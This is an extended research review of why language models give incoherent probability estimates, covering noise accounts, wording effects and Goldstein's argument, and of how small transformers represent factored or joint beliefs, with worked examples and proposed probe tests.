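Both accounts multiply each probability by 1 − 2d and then add d, on average. If some probabilities should come to zero when certain terms are added and others subtracted, the multiplication leaves the total at zero, but each added term raises it by d and each subtracted term lowers it by d. The average total is therefore d, or β/(N + 2β), multiplied by how many more terms are added than subtracted.

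| Sum | Coherent value | Predicted average if d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) | 1 | 1 |
| P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 0 | 0 |
| P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) | 0 | 0.1 |
| Three outcomes, exactly one of which happens | 1 | 1.1 |
| The four combinations of A and B | 1 | 1.2 |

Complements still sum to 1 because the pull toward 0.5 raises one answer by as much as it lowers the other. In the Bayesian Sampler, each unbalanced term can add at most 0.5, which happens when N is zero and every answer is 0.5.

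Neither account predicts conjunction errors on average, as long as d is the same for every question. The formula preserves order, so if "A and B" is less probable than A, its average estimate is lower too. But individual estimates can still break the conjunction rule. If P(A) is 0.30, P(A and B) is 0.25, and the person draws a new sample of eight for each question, the estimate for "A and B" is higher about 30% of the time. Averaging many repeated answers should remove these errors.

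Checking answers against the law of total probability barely detects this kind of bias. Costello and Watts apply their model only to unconditional probabilities. If the same bias affected conditional ones, then in the textile plant example, with d = 0.1, the direct answer for closure would average 0.346 instead of 0.307. The average answers would be 0.306 and 0.694 for the two kinds of newspaper, and 0.191 and 0.399 for closure given each kind, which together imply 0.335 for closure. The direct and implied values differ by about one percentage point, or 0.05 in log-odds. This gap would persist across wordings, but it is far smaller than the persistent residuals of about 0.3 that Potash found in three models.

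### Complements that err in one direction

Under both accounts, the errors in P(A) + P(not A) should cancel over many pairs, but they did not for most of the models described earlier. The sum was too high on average for 14 of the 16 models that Cho and Koshiyama tested. For Qwen3.8-27B, it was too low by 0.264 when Li and colleagues read the first token.

We can fix the noise account by letting the two kinds of mistake have different probabilities. If the reading turns "yes" into "no" with probability d₁ and "no" into "yes" with probability d₀, the credences in a claim and its negation sum to 1 + d₀ − d₁ on average. A prior that favours one answer has a similar effect. Either change can fit any average error, but it then attributes the error to a lean towards "yes" or "no", whatever the question is about.

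In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) found that such leans toward "yes" or "no" are common. They gave 29 models yes/no questions about what follows from words like "probably", for example whether someone who will probably come to a party might come. They measured each model's accuracy separately on questions with the right answer "yes" and those with the right answer "no", and used the lower figure as its score, so a model that always said "yes" would score zero. Only nine of the 29 models scored above chance, and the direction of the lean differed between models.

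A lean towards "no" explains Qwen's averages well. With three possible labels, the probability of "yes" should average 0.33 for a single label and 0.67 for its complement. If the first-token readout captured only 73% of each of these probabilities, the averages would be 0.24 and 0.49. The measured averages were 0.24 for "the label is X", 0.50 for "the label is not X" and 0.43 for "the label is either Y or Z".

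But a fixed lean of this kind would make the probabilities for a label and its negation sum to 0.73 for every label. They summed to 0.53 for "entailment", while for "contradiction" and "negative" the sums differed from 1 by only about 0.11 on average. Qwen's lean therefore depends on the content of the question. It also depends on the readout, since the numbers Qwen stated for the same pairs summed to slightly more than 1.

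The symmetric accounts fit Jev's answers well when the complement is worded "either Y or Z" but badly when it is worded "not X". Jev's average of 0.380 for single labels implies that d is 0.14, which predicts 0.62 for complements. Li and colleagues measured 0.62 with the "either" wording and 0.67 with the "not" wording. A tester who used only the "either" wording would have found that a label and its complement summed to 1.004 on average, and might have concluded that Jev simply pulls its answers towards 0.5.

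Other details count against this conclusion. Jev sometimes answered 0.01 or 0.99, which the Bayesian Sampler cannot produce with d = 0.14. The bias should also disappear near 0.5, but Jev's complementary probabilities deviated most from 1 there, with an average sum of 1.13.

### Wording and familiar puzzles

If two questions mean the same thing but get different answers, at least one must be incoherent with the rest of the set. Sensitivity to wording could account for most of Jev's complement error, since its answers to "not X" and "either Y or Z" differed by about as much as that error. But Qwen's first-token answers to these two questions differed by only 0.106 on average, while its complement error was 0.293.

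Yes/no answers can be even more sensitive to wording. Hasan and colleagues found that accuracy differed by up to 64 percentage points between questions that began "Is it incorrect that" and questions with the same meaning that began "Is it not correct that". Some of this difference may be a reasonable response to English usage, because "Is it not correct that...?" often invites agreement. Hasan and colleagues also say their results conflict with the claim that GPT-5 has a consistent internal probability model, but they did not test GPT-5, and a model's yes/no answers could change with the wording while its stated probabilities stayed the same.

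Random variation between wordings cannot explain persistent residuals, and vague words like "usually" do not always explain them either. In Potash's test, DeepSeek V4-Pro's persistent residual was 0.36 (95% interval 0.04 to 0.57) on items that stated every number and 0.19 on items that used words.

A model may also do well because it recognises a puzzle. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, tested eight models with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models averaged 0.96 accuracy on 50 textbook exercises and 0.59 on 20 counterintuitive ones, but the counterintuitive problems may be harder. Comparing famous puzzles with disguised versions is a better test of recognition. The models solved nearly all the originals, and their performance fell by over 20% on average when Avena and colleagues changed the story.

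One disguised puzzle is based on the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another, and the contestant should then switch. In the new version, the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a valuable "golden" sheep, and the contestant wants the golden sheep. The host does not know that one sheep is special. He opens an unchosen door that hides a sheep, picking at random if there are two, and reveals the ordinary sheep. The probability of this was 1 if the contestant had picked the golden sheep, 1/2 if the contestant had picked the car, and 0 if the contestant had picked the ordinary sheep. The contestant therefore has the golden sheep with probability (1/3)/(1/3 + 1/6), or 2/3, and should stay. Several models output "switch", the answer to the original puzzle.

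Some of the stronger models named the original puzzle despite the disguises, so the size of the drop is only a rough measure of how much the models rely on familiarity.

A wrong answer of this kind can still be coherent. A model that assigns probability 2/3 to winning by switching and 1/3 to winning by staying is wrong about both, but its answers satisfy the complement rule. Familiarity leads to incoherence when it affects a model's answers to some questions in a set but not others. For example, a model might repeat the memorised right answer to a famous puzzle about a conjunction, then estimate the probabilities of the two parts from scratch. Familiarity can also hide incoherence if the only conjunctions in a test are ones that appeared in the model's training data.

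Suggestions in the prompt can have a similar effect. When Avena and colleagues added a wrong answer with another model's justification for it, accuracy fell by 34% on average. A wrong number alone lowered it by 11%. If a user's guess changes the model's probability for A but not its probability for "not A", the two will no longer sum to 1. This could explain why answers became so much less coherent when Andrews and Sarkar added notes from users to their stock prompts.

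### A mixture of viewpoints

Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, describe a language model as a mixture of views, each with its own probability, instead of a single coherent view. Disagreement between the views is not enough to explain incoherence, because averaging coherent views with fixed weights always gives coherent probabilities. If P(A) + P(not A) = 1 in every view, the equation also holds in the average, and so do the conjunction rule and the sums in the earlier table.

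Suppose a model combines two views of the weather and trains in Leeds.

| | Stormy view | Calm view | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Late train | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| Rain and a late train | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.29 |

All three averages are coherent. Suppose, though, that the mention of rain in the question about "rain and a late train" raises the weight of the stormy view to 0.8, while the question about the train alone leaves the weights equal. The conjunction then gets 0.8 × 0.54 + 0.2 × 0.04, or 0.44, which is higher than the 0.35 for a late train. A mixture of coherent views can therefore break the conjunction rule only if the weights change with the question.

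For conditional probabilities, however, the weights have to change for the answers to stay coherent. The probability of a late train given rain is 0.60 in the stormy view and 0.20 in the calm one. Averaging these with equal weights gives 0.40, but the averages in the table require 0.29/0.55, or 0.53. Rain is much more likely in the stormy view, so supposing that it rains should raise that view's weight from 0.50 to 0.82. A model that did not make this adjustment would break the product rule even if its unconditional answers were coherent.

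Wu and colleagues tested whether irrelevant context changes a model's answers. For example, they put a sentence about tourists visiting a castle before an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. They compared the distribution of answers with and without the extra sentences. Answers that changed less were more likely to be correct. On one arithmetic benchmark, a correct answer was more stable than an incorrect one 92% of the time, but on high school statistics questions the figure was 60%, compared with 50% by chance.

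These results show that context can change the answers, but the experiment did not measure the weights of any views. Noise or sensitivity to wording could produce the same changes. A more direct test would state the same viewpoint in every prompt and check whether the answers became more coherent. Imannezhad and colleagues assigned GPT-5 one persona for each session, and its answers still broke the conjunction rule in 18.8% of cases. But a persona may leave many other assumptions open, such as how the national vote is going.

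### Goldstein's argument that incoherence is unavoidable

Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that models built to predict the next word cannot give coherent probabilities when a user asks about related events in separate sessions. On his account, a model that writes "30%" is predicting which number is likely to come next in the text rather than working out how likely the event is.

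In his example, A and B cannot both be true, and the model is undecided between three coherent sets of probabilities.

| Weight | P(A) | P(B) | P(A or B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Weighted average | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.46 |

If the model always gives its most probable answer, it gives 30% for A and 40% for B, since each of those answers has a weight of 0.4 and the alternatives have only 0.3 each. But for "A or B", the answer 30% has a combined weight of 0.6, so the model gives 30% instead of 70%. A bettor using these probabilities would buy a $100 bet on A for $30 and one on B for $40, then sell one on "A or B" for $30. Since A and B can't both happen, the payouts cancel and the bettor loses $40 whatever happens.

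The weighted averages in the last row are coherent, so the incoherence comes from picking one number instead of averaging. A committee that takes a separate majority vote on each question can contradict itself in the same way. A model that samples its answers at random can also be incoherent, because it can take its answer for A from one row and its answer for B from another.

Goldstein assumes that the model's token probabilities are consistent with the meanings of sentences, so that the weight it gives to "A is 30% likely" fits the weights it gives to related claims. He also assumes that no single row has a weight of 0.5 or more. His argument also requires a case like the one above, where the less likely rows differ on A and on B but match on "A or B". He makes an exception for questions asked in the same session, because the model can then fit each new answer to its earlier ones.

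A model could avoid the problem by averaging before it answers, so that "21%" becomes the most probable continuation. Goldstein replies that training discourages such certainty, because the text that models learn from contains varied claims about probability. This is plausible when the model answers immediately, but much less so when it first writes out a calculation. If the calculation ends in 0.307, the training objective rewards the model for giving 0.307 a probability near 1 as the final answer. Goldstein also treats later training on human feedback as irrelevant, although it can reward good answers instead of imitation of varied text.

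Recent models are coherent enough to limit what Goldstein's argument can explain. Potash asked every question in a separate session, so the exception for shared sessions does not apply. On the source and fault items that stated all the numbers, GPT-6.1 Sol's average residual was 0.000. Goldstein could reply that the model had nothing to be uncertain about, since these answers can be calculated. But on items described in words, GPT-6.1 Sol's persistent residual was only 0.11, and the estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 was 0.00, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.17.

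None of this shows that any model is coherent on every question, as ideal rationality would require. Goldstein may be right that no next-word predictor will ever meet that standard, but his argument doesn't predict how large the errors should be or explain why GPT's average residual is less than a quarter of Claude Haiku 5.5's.

The results for Qwen3.8-27B are a different problem for Goldstein's argument. He expects coherent token probabilities to produce incoherent statements, but Qwen's first-token probabilities were much less coherent than the numbers it stated. His assumption that token probabilities reflect meaning fails for this model, so its incoherence needs another explanation.

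If a model picks its answers from a spread of coherent possibilities, as his mechanism proposes, then the average of many sampled answers should be coherent even when the most frequent answers are not. GPT-OSS-120B offers little support for this prediction, since averaging its answers over several sessions made them only modestly more coherent. GLM 5.3 looks more promising, because most of its incoherence varied with the wording.

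### Telling the explanations apart

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same model, so a tester may need several of the following tests.

| Explanation | Predicted pattern | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric noise | Complements sum to 1 on average; each unbalanced term adds d; single answers can break the conjunction rule | Average many repeated answers: conjunction errors should disappear, but the bias in unbalanced sums should remain |
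| Pull towards a symmetric prior | The same averages, with every answer between d and 1 − d | Look for answers outside that range, and check whether more evidence in the prompt reduces the bias |
| Lean towards "yes" or "no" | Complements sum to more than 1, or less than 1, for most questions | Replace "yes" and "no" with other labels, or ask for a number |
| Wording or familiarity | Answers change when the meaning or structure stays the same | Ask in several wordings, and change the names and story |
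| Viewpoints whose weights change | Answers move towards the scenario that each question brings to mind | State the same viewpoint in every prompt |
| Picking one number from a spread | The most frequent answers are incoherent, but the averages are coherent | Sample each answer many times and compare the most frequent value with the mean |

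## Joint and factored belief representations in trained networks

Testing a model's answers can narrow down why they are incoherent, but it can't show what the model encodes before it answers. Researchers have studied this directly in small networks trained on artificial sequences. Because they know how each sequence was produced, they can calculate the ideal credences after every token and check whether the network encodes them, and in what form.

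### Credences about hidden states

A hidden Markov model is a simple machine that produces sequences. It is always in one of several hidden states. At each step it outputs a token and moves to a new state or stays where it is, with probabilities that depend on its current state. An observer who knows how the machine works but sees only the tokens can keep a probability for each state and update it after each token. If η is the row of current probabilities and x is the new token, the updated row is

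η′ = ηTₓ / (sum of the entries of ηTₓ),

where the entry of the matrix Tₓ in row i and column j is the probability that a machine in state i outputs x and moves to state j. This is Bayes' theorem, applied once per token.

One such machine, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. With one choice of settings, the observer starts by giving each state a probability of 1/3, and seeing the token 0 changes the probabilities to 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. A second 0 would change them to 0.73, 0.13 and 0.13, while a 1 instead would change them to 0.32, 0.51 and 0.17. We can draw each set of three probabilities as a point in a triangle. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales.

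Shai, Marzen and colleagues looked for this pattern inside a transformer, the type of network behind most large language models, in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024). They trained it only to predict the next token of Mess3 sequences. They recorded its residual stream, the list of numbers (64 in this network) that it holds for each position in the text and that each layer adds to. A linear regression from these numbers to the three ideal probabilities reproduced the fractal.

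A regression with 64 inputs might fit almost any shape, so it needs controls. The fractal still appeared when Shai and colleagues fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. It disappeared when they shuffled the ideal probabilities among the sequences.

The network encoded more than it needed to predict the next token. In another process, each group of three bits consists of two random bits and a third that is 1 if exactly one of the first two is 1. An observer of this process can be in 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between the belief states closely (R² = 0.95) and distances between next-token predictions only loosely (R² = 0.31). No single layer contained the whole pattern, so the analysis had to combine the activations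 of all the layers.

These experiments established that the credences can be read from the network, but not how the network updates them. The machines also had at most five hidden states. For natural language, the ideal distribution would have far more dimensions than a residual stream, so a network could encode it only in compressed form. One way to compress it is to encode separate distributions for separate parts of the world.

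### When factoring loses nothing

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) worked out when this compression loses no predictive information. They start from the predictive vector, which contains everything in the context that is relevant to predicting future tokens. If two contexts have the same predictive vector, every possible continuation is equally probable after either one. For a hidden Markov model, the observer's row of state probabilities serves as this vector.

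Suppose several machines run side by side, each with its own predictive vector. A network could encode these vectors as a tensor product or as a direct sum. The tensor product multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. For two independent coins that each land heads with probability 2/3, the vectors (2/3, 1/3) and (2/3, 1/3) give (4/9, 2/9, 2/9, 1/9), the joint distribution over the four outcomes. The direct sum keeps each vector in its own separate dimensions. Since each coin's two probabilities sum to 1, this takes only one number per coin, here 2/3 and 2/3.

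If machine n has a predictive vector with dₙ entries, a joint representation of all N machines needs d₁ × d₂ × … × d_N − 1 dimensions, and a factored one needs (d₁ − 1) + (d₂ − 1) + … + (d_N − 1). For ten coins, the joint representation needs 1,023 dimensions and the factored one needs 10.

The factored form loses nothing if the machines are conditionally independent given the observed token. This means that the update for each token splits into a separate update for each machine:

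Tₓ = T¹ₓ ⊗ T²ₓ ⊗ … ⊗ Tᴺₓ,

where ⊗ is the tensor product and Tⁿₓ acts only on the vector of machine n. Applying this to a product of vectors gives

(η¹ ⊗ η² ⊗ … ⊗ ηᴺ)Tₓ = η¹T¹ₓ ⊗ η²T²ₓ ⊗ … ⊗ ηᴺTᴺₓ,

which is again a product. Credences that start out independent therefore stay independent however many tokens arrive. We can always recover the joint distribution by multiplying the separate ones, so storing it as well would add no information.

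Other evidence cannot be split in this way. In the earlier coin example, the witness reports that at least one of two fair coins is heads. This rules out two tails and leaves the other three outcomes, which no pair of separate updates to the two coins can do. The resulting joint distribution is not a product of its marginals, so a factored representation, which keeps only the marginals, cannot represent it.

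| Situation | Joint form (both, only A, only B, neither) | Factored form | Total correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fair coins, at least one heads | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 | 2/3, 2/3 | 0.25 bits |
| Two independent weighted coins | 4/9, 2/9, 2/9, 1/9 | 2/3, 2/3 | 0 |
| Two lamps on one switch | 2/3, 0, 0, 1/3 | 2/3, 2/3 | 0.92 bits |

The factored forms are identical, so a network that encoded only these could not distinguish the three situations. Total correlation measures what the factored form leaves out. It is the relative entropy between the joint distribution and the product of its marginals, which equals the sum over rows of p × log₂(p/q), where p is a row's true probability and q is the product of its marginal probabilities.

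Two machines can be conditionally independent even when one affects the other. For example, one machine might produce the weather in Leeds and another the trains, with today's weather affecting both today's trains and the hidden state of the railway. An observer who sees the weather each day can use it to update their credences about the railway, and the two sets of credences remain independent. The predicted outputs are still dependent. If the probability of rain is 0.40 and that of a late train is 0.50 given rain and 0.30 otherwise, the overall probability of a late train is 0.38. The probability of both rain and a late train is 0.20, whereas the product of the marginals is 0.40 × 0.38, or 0.152. A network can therefore have factored credences about hidden states and still give a correct joint probability for events that depend on each other.

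### Five machines behind one token

To find out which form networks learn, Shai and colleagues ran five machines at once. Three were versions of Mess3. The other two were Bloch Walks, which no finite hidden Markov model can reproduce but whose predictive vectors also have three entries. At each step, the researchers combined the five outputs into a single token with 432 possible values. The networks received only this token, with no indication that it stood for five separate outputs.

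A joint representation of the five machines has 242 dimensions (3⁵ − 1), and a factored one has 10 (5 × 2). Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so Shai and colleagues counted the directions that together accounted for 95% of the variance. They expected this count to be 135 for a joint representation and 10 for a factored one, and found that it was 11 in the trained transformer.

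This network's residual stream had only 120 numbers per position, too few for the joint form. More telling, networks with 480 numbers, about twice as many as the joint form needs, also learned the factored form. Older recurrent networks also tended toward the factored form, but less strongly. One with 32 numbers used about 10 directions, and one with 64 used about 16.

A low count alone does not show that each machine has its own directions, so Shai and colleagues varied the outputs of one machine while holding the other four fixed, and recorded which directions the activations moved in. The five machines used 14 directions when counted separately and 12 when counted together, so their directions overlapped only slightly. The separation was already present in the embedding, the table that converts each token into numbers before the first layer.

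The count also fell to 10 when the machines formed a chain, with each machine's behaviour depending on the output of the one before it. As the theorem predicts, this dependence did not require a joint representation.

But these experiments only show which format a network learns when both are equally accurate. The ideal credences about the machines were independent after every sequence, so the joint form would have contained no extra information. The experiments therefore don't test whether networks discard dependence that matters.

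### Factoring under noise

The factored form was less accurate in a further test, in which Shai and colleagues replaced each token, with probability ε, with a random one before the network saw it. A token is informative about all five machines if it is genuine and about none if it was replaced. Because the observer doesn't know which is the case, its credences about the machines depend on one another.

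Suppose someone flips two fair coins and reports "heads, heads", but half of all reports are random pairs and the rest are accurate. The probability of two heads is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625, and each of the other three combinations has probability 0.125. Each coin therefore has a 0.75 probability of heads, but multiplying these marginals gives 0.5625, which is too low. Learning that the first coin was tails would mean the report was random, so the probability of heads on the second coin would drop to 0.5.

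The networks first settled on about 10 directions within a few hundred training steps at every noise level ε from 0.001 to 0.5. They stayed close to the factored form at noise levels up to 0.05, but from 0.1 upwards they gradually used more directions as further training reduced the prediction error. Even at 0.5, the final spread of variance looked more like the factored form than the joint one.

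Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have an inductive bias towards factoring, meaning that training tends to find factored solutions even when others would predict better. In support of this, the networks passed through the factored form early in training, even at noise levels where it lost a lot of information. However, the cause may not be specific to transformers. If the separate credences account for most of the possible improvement in prediction, gradient descent would learn them before the links between them in any architecture.

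The persistence at low noise is weaker evidence, because little information is lost there. Counting the dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variance can also miss dependence between the predictive vectors if a network encodes it in directions with little variance. The regressions don't rule this out, because Shai and colleagues fitted them only to the separate vectors.

They think that large language models may also use factored representations, because a joint representation of everything in their training data could never fit. That seems right for the world as a whole, but it leaves open which propositions a model represents separately. A model might encode the weather and the trains in Leeds in one part, with a full joint distribution, and football results in another. So evidence that a model factors in general is not evidence that it represents any particular A and B separately.

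### Agents that respond to each other

Influence between the machines in the chain ran in only one direction. In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) studied agents that respond to each other, as in a conversation. Each agent is a machine with a hidden memory, and its output is the other agent's input.

The two agents' memories keep affecting each other, but only through the agents' outputs. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that if an observer sees all the outputs and starts with independent credences about the memories, the credences stay independent, so the observer doesn't need joint credences. They also prove that any process with two streams of outputs can be described as two agents in such a loop, although the agents may need such large memories that the description saves nothing.

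One study trained transformers on the combined outputs of several agents. A linear regression recovered the ideal credences about each agent with an R² of at least 0.992. In another experiment, agents in a ring passed messages to their neighbours, and the number of directions the networks used grew slowly as the ring got larger. For three, four and five agents, a joint representation would have needed 19, 52 and 124 directions to cover 95% of the variance, which is 2.5 to 11 times as many as the networks used.

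Ehrlich and colleagues also tested whether the networks use these representations. They took the credences about one agent from a different sequence, wrote them into the directions for that agent, and left the other agent's directions unchanged. They then compared the network's next-token predictions with the ideal predictions for this new combination of credences. The edit closed about 98% of the gap between an edit with no effect and the ideal. This is much better evidence of use than a regression, which can find information that a network never uses. Edits of this kind did not work well for some other processes.

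The result changed when they removed one agent's outputs from the sequence. The observer must then infer the missing outputs, and each guess affects the credences about both memories. In the process they tested, the ideal credences went from 8 dimensions in factored form to about 22 in a joint form that cannot be separated. Networks given both agents' outputs used 16 directions on average, and those given only one agent's outputs used 27. The networks with one agent's outputs used more directions in all ten comparisons, although neither average matches the ideal closely.

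Transformers can therefore go beyond a factored representation when the data require it. Ordinary text probably resembles the version with missing outputs more than the complete one, because writers leave out most of what caused the events they describe. However, counting directions does not show that the additional ones encode the correct dependence.

### Evidence about a common cause

In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) examined dependence more directly, using even smaller networks. They trained 45 transformers with 4,051 parameters each. The data were groups of three tokens in random order, one for a cause and two for its effects. The cause was positive or negative with equal probability, and each effect matched it with probability p (0.7, 0.8 or 0.9). Each value of p had its own set of token symbols.

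The effects depend on each other only through the cause. With p = 0.9, one positive effect raises the probability of a positive cause from 0.5 to 0.9, and a second raises it to 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99. In log-odds, each positive effect adds ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If one effect is positive and the other negative, they cancel and the probability returns to 0.5.

For one of the three sets of symbols, Mohammadpour and Franke never trained the network to predict the cause after both effects. The network still combined the evidence in roughly the right way, though two matching effects moved its log-odds by less than twice as much as one did. It seems to have transferred a method it learned from the other symbols.

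The researchers traced the network's method. After the network combines the tokens, one direction in the residual stream encodes only whether the evidence favours a positive cause, a negative cause or neither, so its value is about the same after one positive effect as after two. The final normalisation step does the rest of the calculation by dividing the activations by their overall size. That size is smaller after two matching effects than after one, so the division amplifies the evidence more after two.

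Mohammadpour and Franke then changed the activations along this direction after a single effect and measured two predictions: the probability of a positive cause, P(C), and the probability that the other effect is positive, P(E). By the law of total probability, P(E) = P(C) × p + (1 − P(C)) × (1 − p), which is the same as

2P(E) − 1 = (2p − 1) × (2P(C) − 1).

With p = 0.9, an edit that moves P(C) from 0.5 to 0.9 should move P(E) from 0.5 to 0.82. The researchers call this a joint dependency intervention. The two predictions followed the expected relationship closely across the range of edits, and the errors were smallest for p = 0.9.

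The experiment is a useful model for testing larger networks, because one internal change had to shift two different predictions by the right amounts. It also shows that dependence need not appear in the activations as a joint distribution. The direction encodes only a belief about the cause. How strongly each effect depends on the cause is fixed in the data, so the network could store it in its weights and apply it when making a prediction. A tester who looked only for a vector of joint probabilities would miss this form of representation.

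### Truth probes and compound statements

Researchers have mostly studied whether large language models' activations distinguish true statements from false ones. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of probe on simple statements about topics such as cities, inventors and animal classes. They then applied the probes to compound statements that joined two simple ones with "and" or "or". They used Llama-3.1-8B, which is several generations old.

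Bao and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. All four probes scored above 0.5 on both kinds of compound statement, and they did notably better on "and" than on "or" for animal classes, chemical symbols and Spanish–English translations. The probes relied on information in the model's trained weights. When the researchers replaced those weights with random numbers, probes trained and tested on simple statements about animals scored 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the original weights.

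Probes trained on positive statements transferred to negated statements on none of the six topics for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-3.1-8B and all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues infer that more capable models represent truth more consistently.

They say that to succeed on compound statements, the model must judge both parts, interpret "and" or "or", and work out the truth of the whole. But a probe could rank the statements perfectly without the last two steps, for example by scoring each statement as the average truth of its two parts.

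| Parts | Score | "A and B" | "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 1 | true | true |
| One true | 0.5 | false | true |
| Both false | 0 | false | false |

The AUROC is 1 for both "and" and "or" statements, because true "and" statements score 1 and false ones at most 0.5, while true "or" statements score at least 0.5 and false ones 0. A better test would check whether "A or B" scores higher than "A and B" when exactly one part is true.

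Even a probe that did respond to "and" would not have measured a joint probability, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a probe gave 0.80 to every true conjunction, 0.70 to every false one and 0.60 to each of their parts, its AUROC for conjunctions would be perfect, but every conjunction would break the conjunction rule. Squaring every score would preserve the ranking but change the result of almost any test of the product rule.

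A probe's score is also not necessarily a credence. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that many probes measure how far an activation lies from a boundary between true and false statements. A score of 0.5 could mean that the language model is uncertain or that the probe can't tell true statements from false ones. Testers can rescale the scores to match how often statements are true, but that calibrates the probe against the facts, not against the model's own uncertainty. For compound statements, Bao and colleagues used only AUROC, which doesn't measure calibration. They also leave open whether the model uses the information their probes read.

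Facts such as which country a city is in are also poorly suited to testing for dependence. If a model is nearly certain about both parts of a conjunction, the joint probability is close to 0 or 1 and the two parts can show almost no dependence.

### What a test in a large model would have to show

The belief-geometry experiments used small networks and artificial data, and the researchers knew the hidden states in advance. For a large language model trained on text, researchers have no list of the parts into which it divides the world and cannot calculate its ideal credences exactly. Ehrlich and colleagues think the essential next step is to find such representations without knowing the right answer.

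A tester can avoid some of this by putting the uncertainty in the prompt. The two coins, the weighted coins and the lamps all have marginals of 2/3, but P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B) is −1/9, 0 and 2/9 respectively. A probe for dependence would have to recover this difference from the activations, and because the marginals are the same, it could not do so by reading the credences in A and B separately.

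The probe could still succeed by recognising words such as "switch". The tester should therefore train it on some stories and test it on others in which the dependence arises differently, for example through a shared supplier or a rule that only one of two candidates can win. The probe should do better than one trained on the words alone, and it should fail when the dependence labels are shuffled. If the tester reads the activations after the question about "A and B", success might reflect a calculation that the model started only when asked. Success at the end of the evidence, before any question, would be better evidence that the model already had a joint representation.

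An intervention should then change the dependence without changing the marginals. If the model starts with the credences for two independent weighted coins, moving its activations towards those for the lamps or the fair coins should have the following effects.

| Probability | Start: independent coins | Moved to the lamps | Moved to the fair coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| B | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
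| A and B | 4/9 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| B given A | 2/3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| A or B | 8/9 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Exactly one | 4/9 | 0 | 2/3 |

The last four rows have to change together and by the right amounts. If only the answer about "A and B" changed, the tester would have found a direction that affects that answer, not a joint representation. Edits of the same size in random directions should not produce this pattern of changes.

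The tester could also edit the activations to make the model certain of A, then measure the probability of B. In a joint representation, that probability should rise to 1 for the lamps, fall to 1/2 for the fair coins and stay at 2/3 for the independent coins. If A and B had separate, unconnected representations, it would stay at 2/3 in all three cases.

A failed test would be harder to interpret than a successful one, because the model might encode the dependence in a form that a linear probe can't read, store it in its weights as the common-cause networks may do, or recalculate it from the prompt after the edit. A successful result would apply only to the propositions tested.

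## Whether incoherent answers show factored tracking

Few testers can edit a model's activations, so most must judge from its answers whether it tracks A and B separately. None of the studies described so far directly tests whether answers that break a probability rule are evidence of separate tracking. This section therefore starts with derivations from the probability rules, then applies them to published results.

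### Multiplied marginals are coherent

Suppose a model stores only P(A) = a and P(B) = b, and answers every question about a combination by multiplying. It gives ab to "both", a(1 − b) to "only A", (1 − a)b to "only B" and (1 − a)(1 − b) to "neither". These four numbers are never negative and always sum to 1, so they form a joint distribution. The model's answers therefore satisfy the complement rule and the conjunction rule, since ab cannot exceed a or b. All the sums that Zhu and Griffiths tested would come to zero, and no bettor could guarantee a profit. But the answers are wrong when A and B are dependent. For the two lamps on one switch, the model would give 4/9 to both being on, instead of 2/3.

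Masked diffusion language models factor in this way by design. Such a model starts with a text full of blanks and fills in several at a time, drawing each token from its own marginal. Asadov, Kayumov and colleagues give an example in *How Much Dependency Can a Marginal Rule See?* (2026), where two blanks should read either "New York" or "Los Angeles", with equal probability. A model that fills both at once will write "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time. Both marginals are correct, and the four combinations, at 1/4 each, form a valid distribution. *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) proves that the error of such a product has two parts, the total correlation and the errors in the separate marginals, and concludes that perfect marginals remove only the second. The same arithmetic applies to credences, although these results concern token probabilities.

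The inference also fails in the other direction, because multiplying two credences can never break the conjunction rule, and so a violation is no evidence that the model multiplies. A model might still hold separate credences and combine them badly. In the Leeds example, the model gave 0.40 to rain, 0.30 to a late train and 0.35 to both, which is exactly the average of the first two. But a model with a full joint distribution could give the same three answers if noise or wording distorted one of them, so the error doesn't show how the model stores its credences.

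### Where factoring breaks the product rule

Factoring can cause incoherence once the tester adds evidence. In the earlier two-coin example, the witness has confirmed that at least one coin landed heads. The table compares the correct answers with those of a factored model that computes each marginal correctly from its prompt.

| Question | Correct | Factored |
|---|---|---|
| First coin heads (A) | 2/3 | 2/3 |
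| Second coin heads (B) | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| A and B | 1/3 | 4/9 |
| A or B | 1 | 8/9 |
| B, after adding "the first coin landed heads" | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B, after adding "the first coin landed tails" | 1 | 1 |

The factored model gets the last two rows right without a stored joint distribution, because it can calculate a new marginal for B from the witness's answer and the new fact together.

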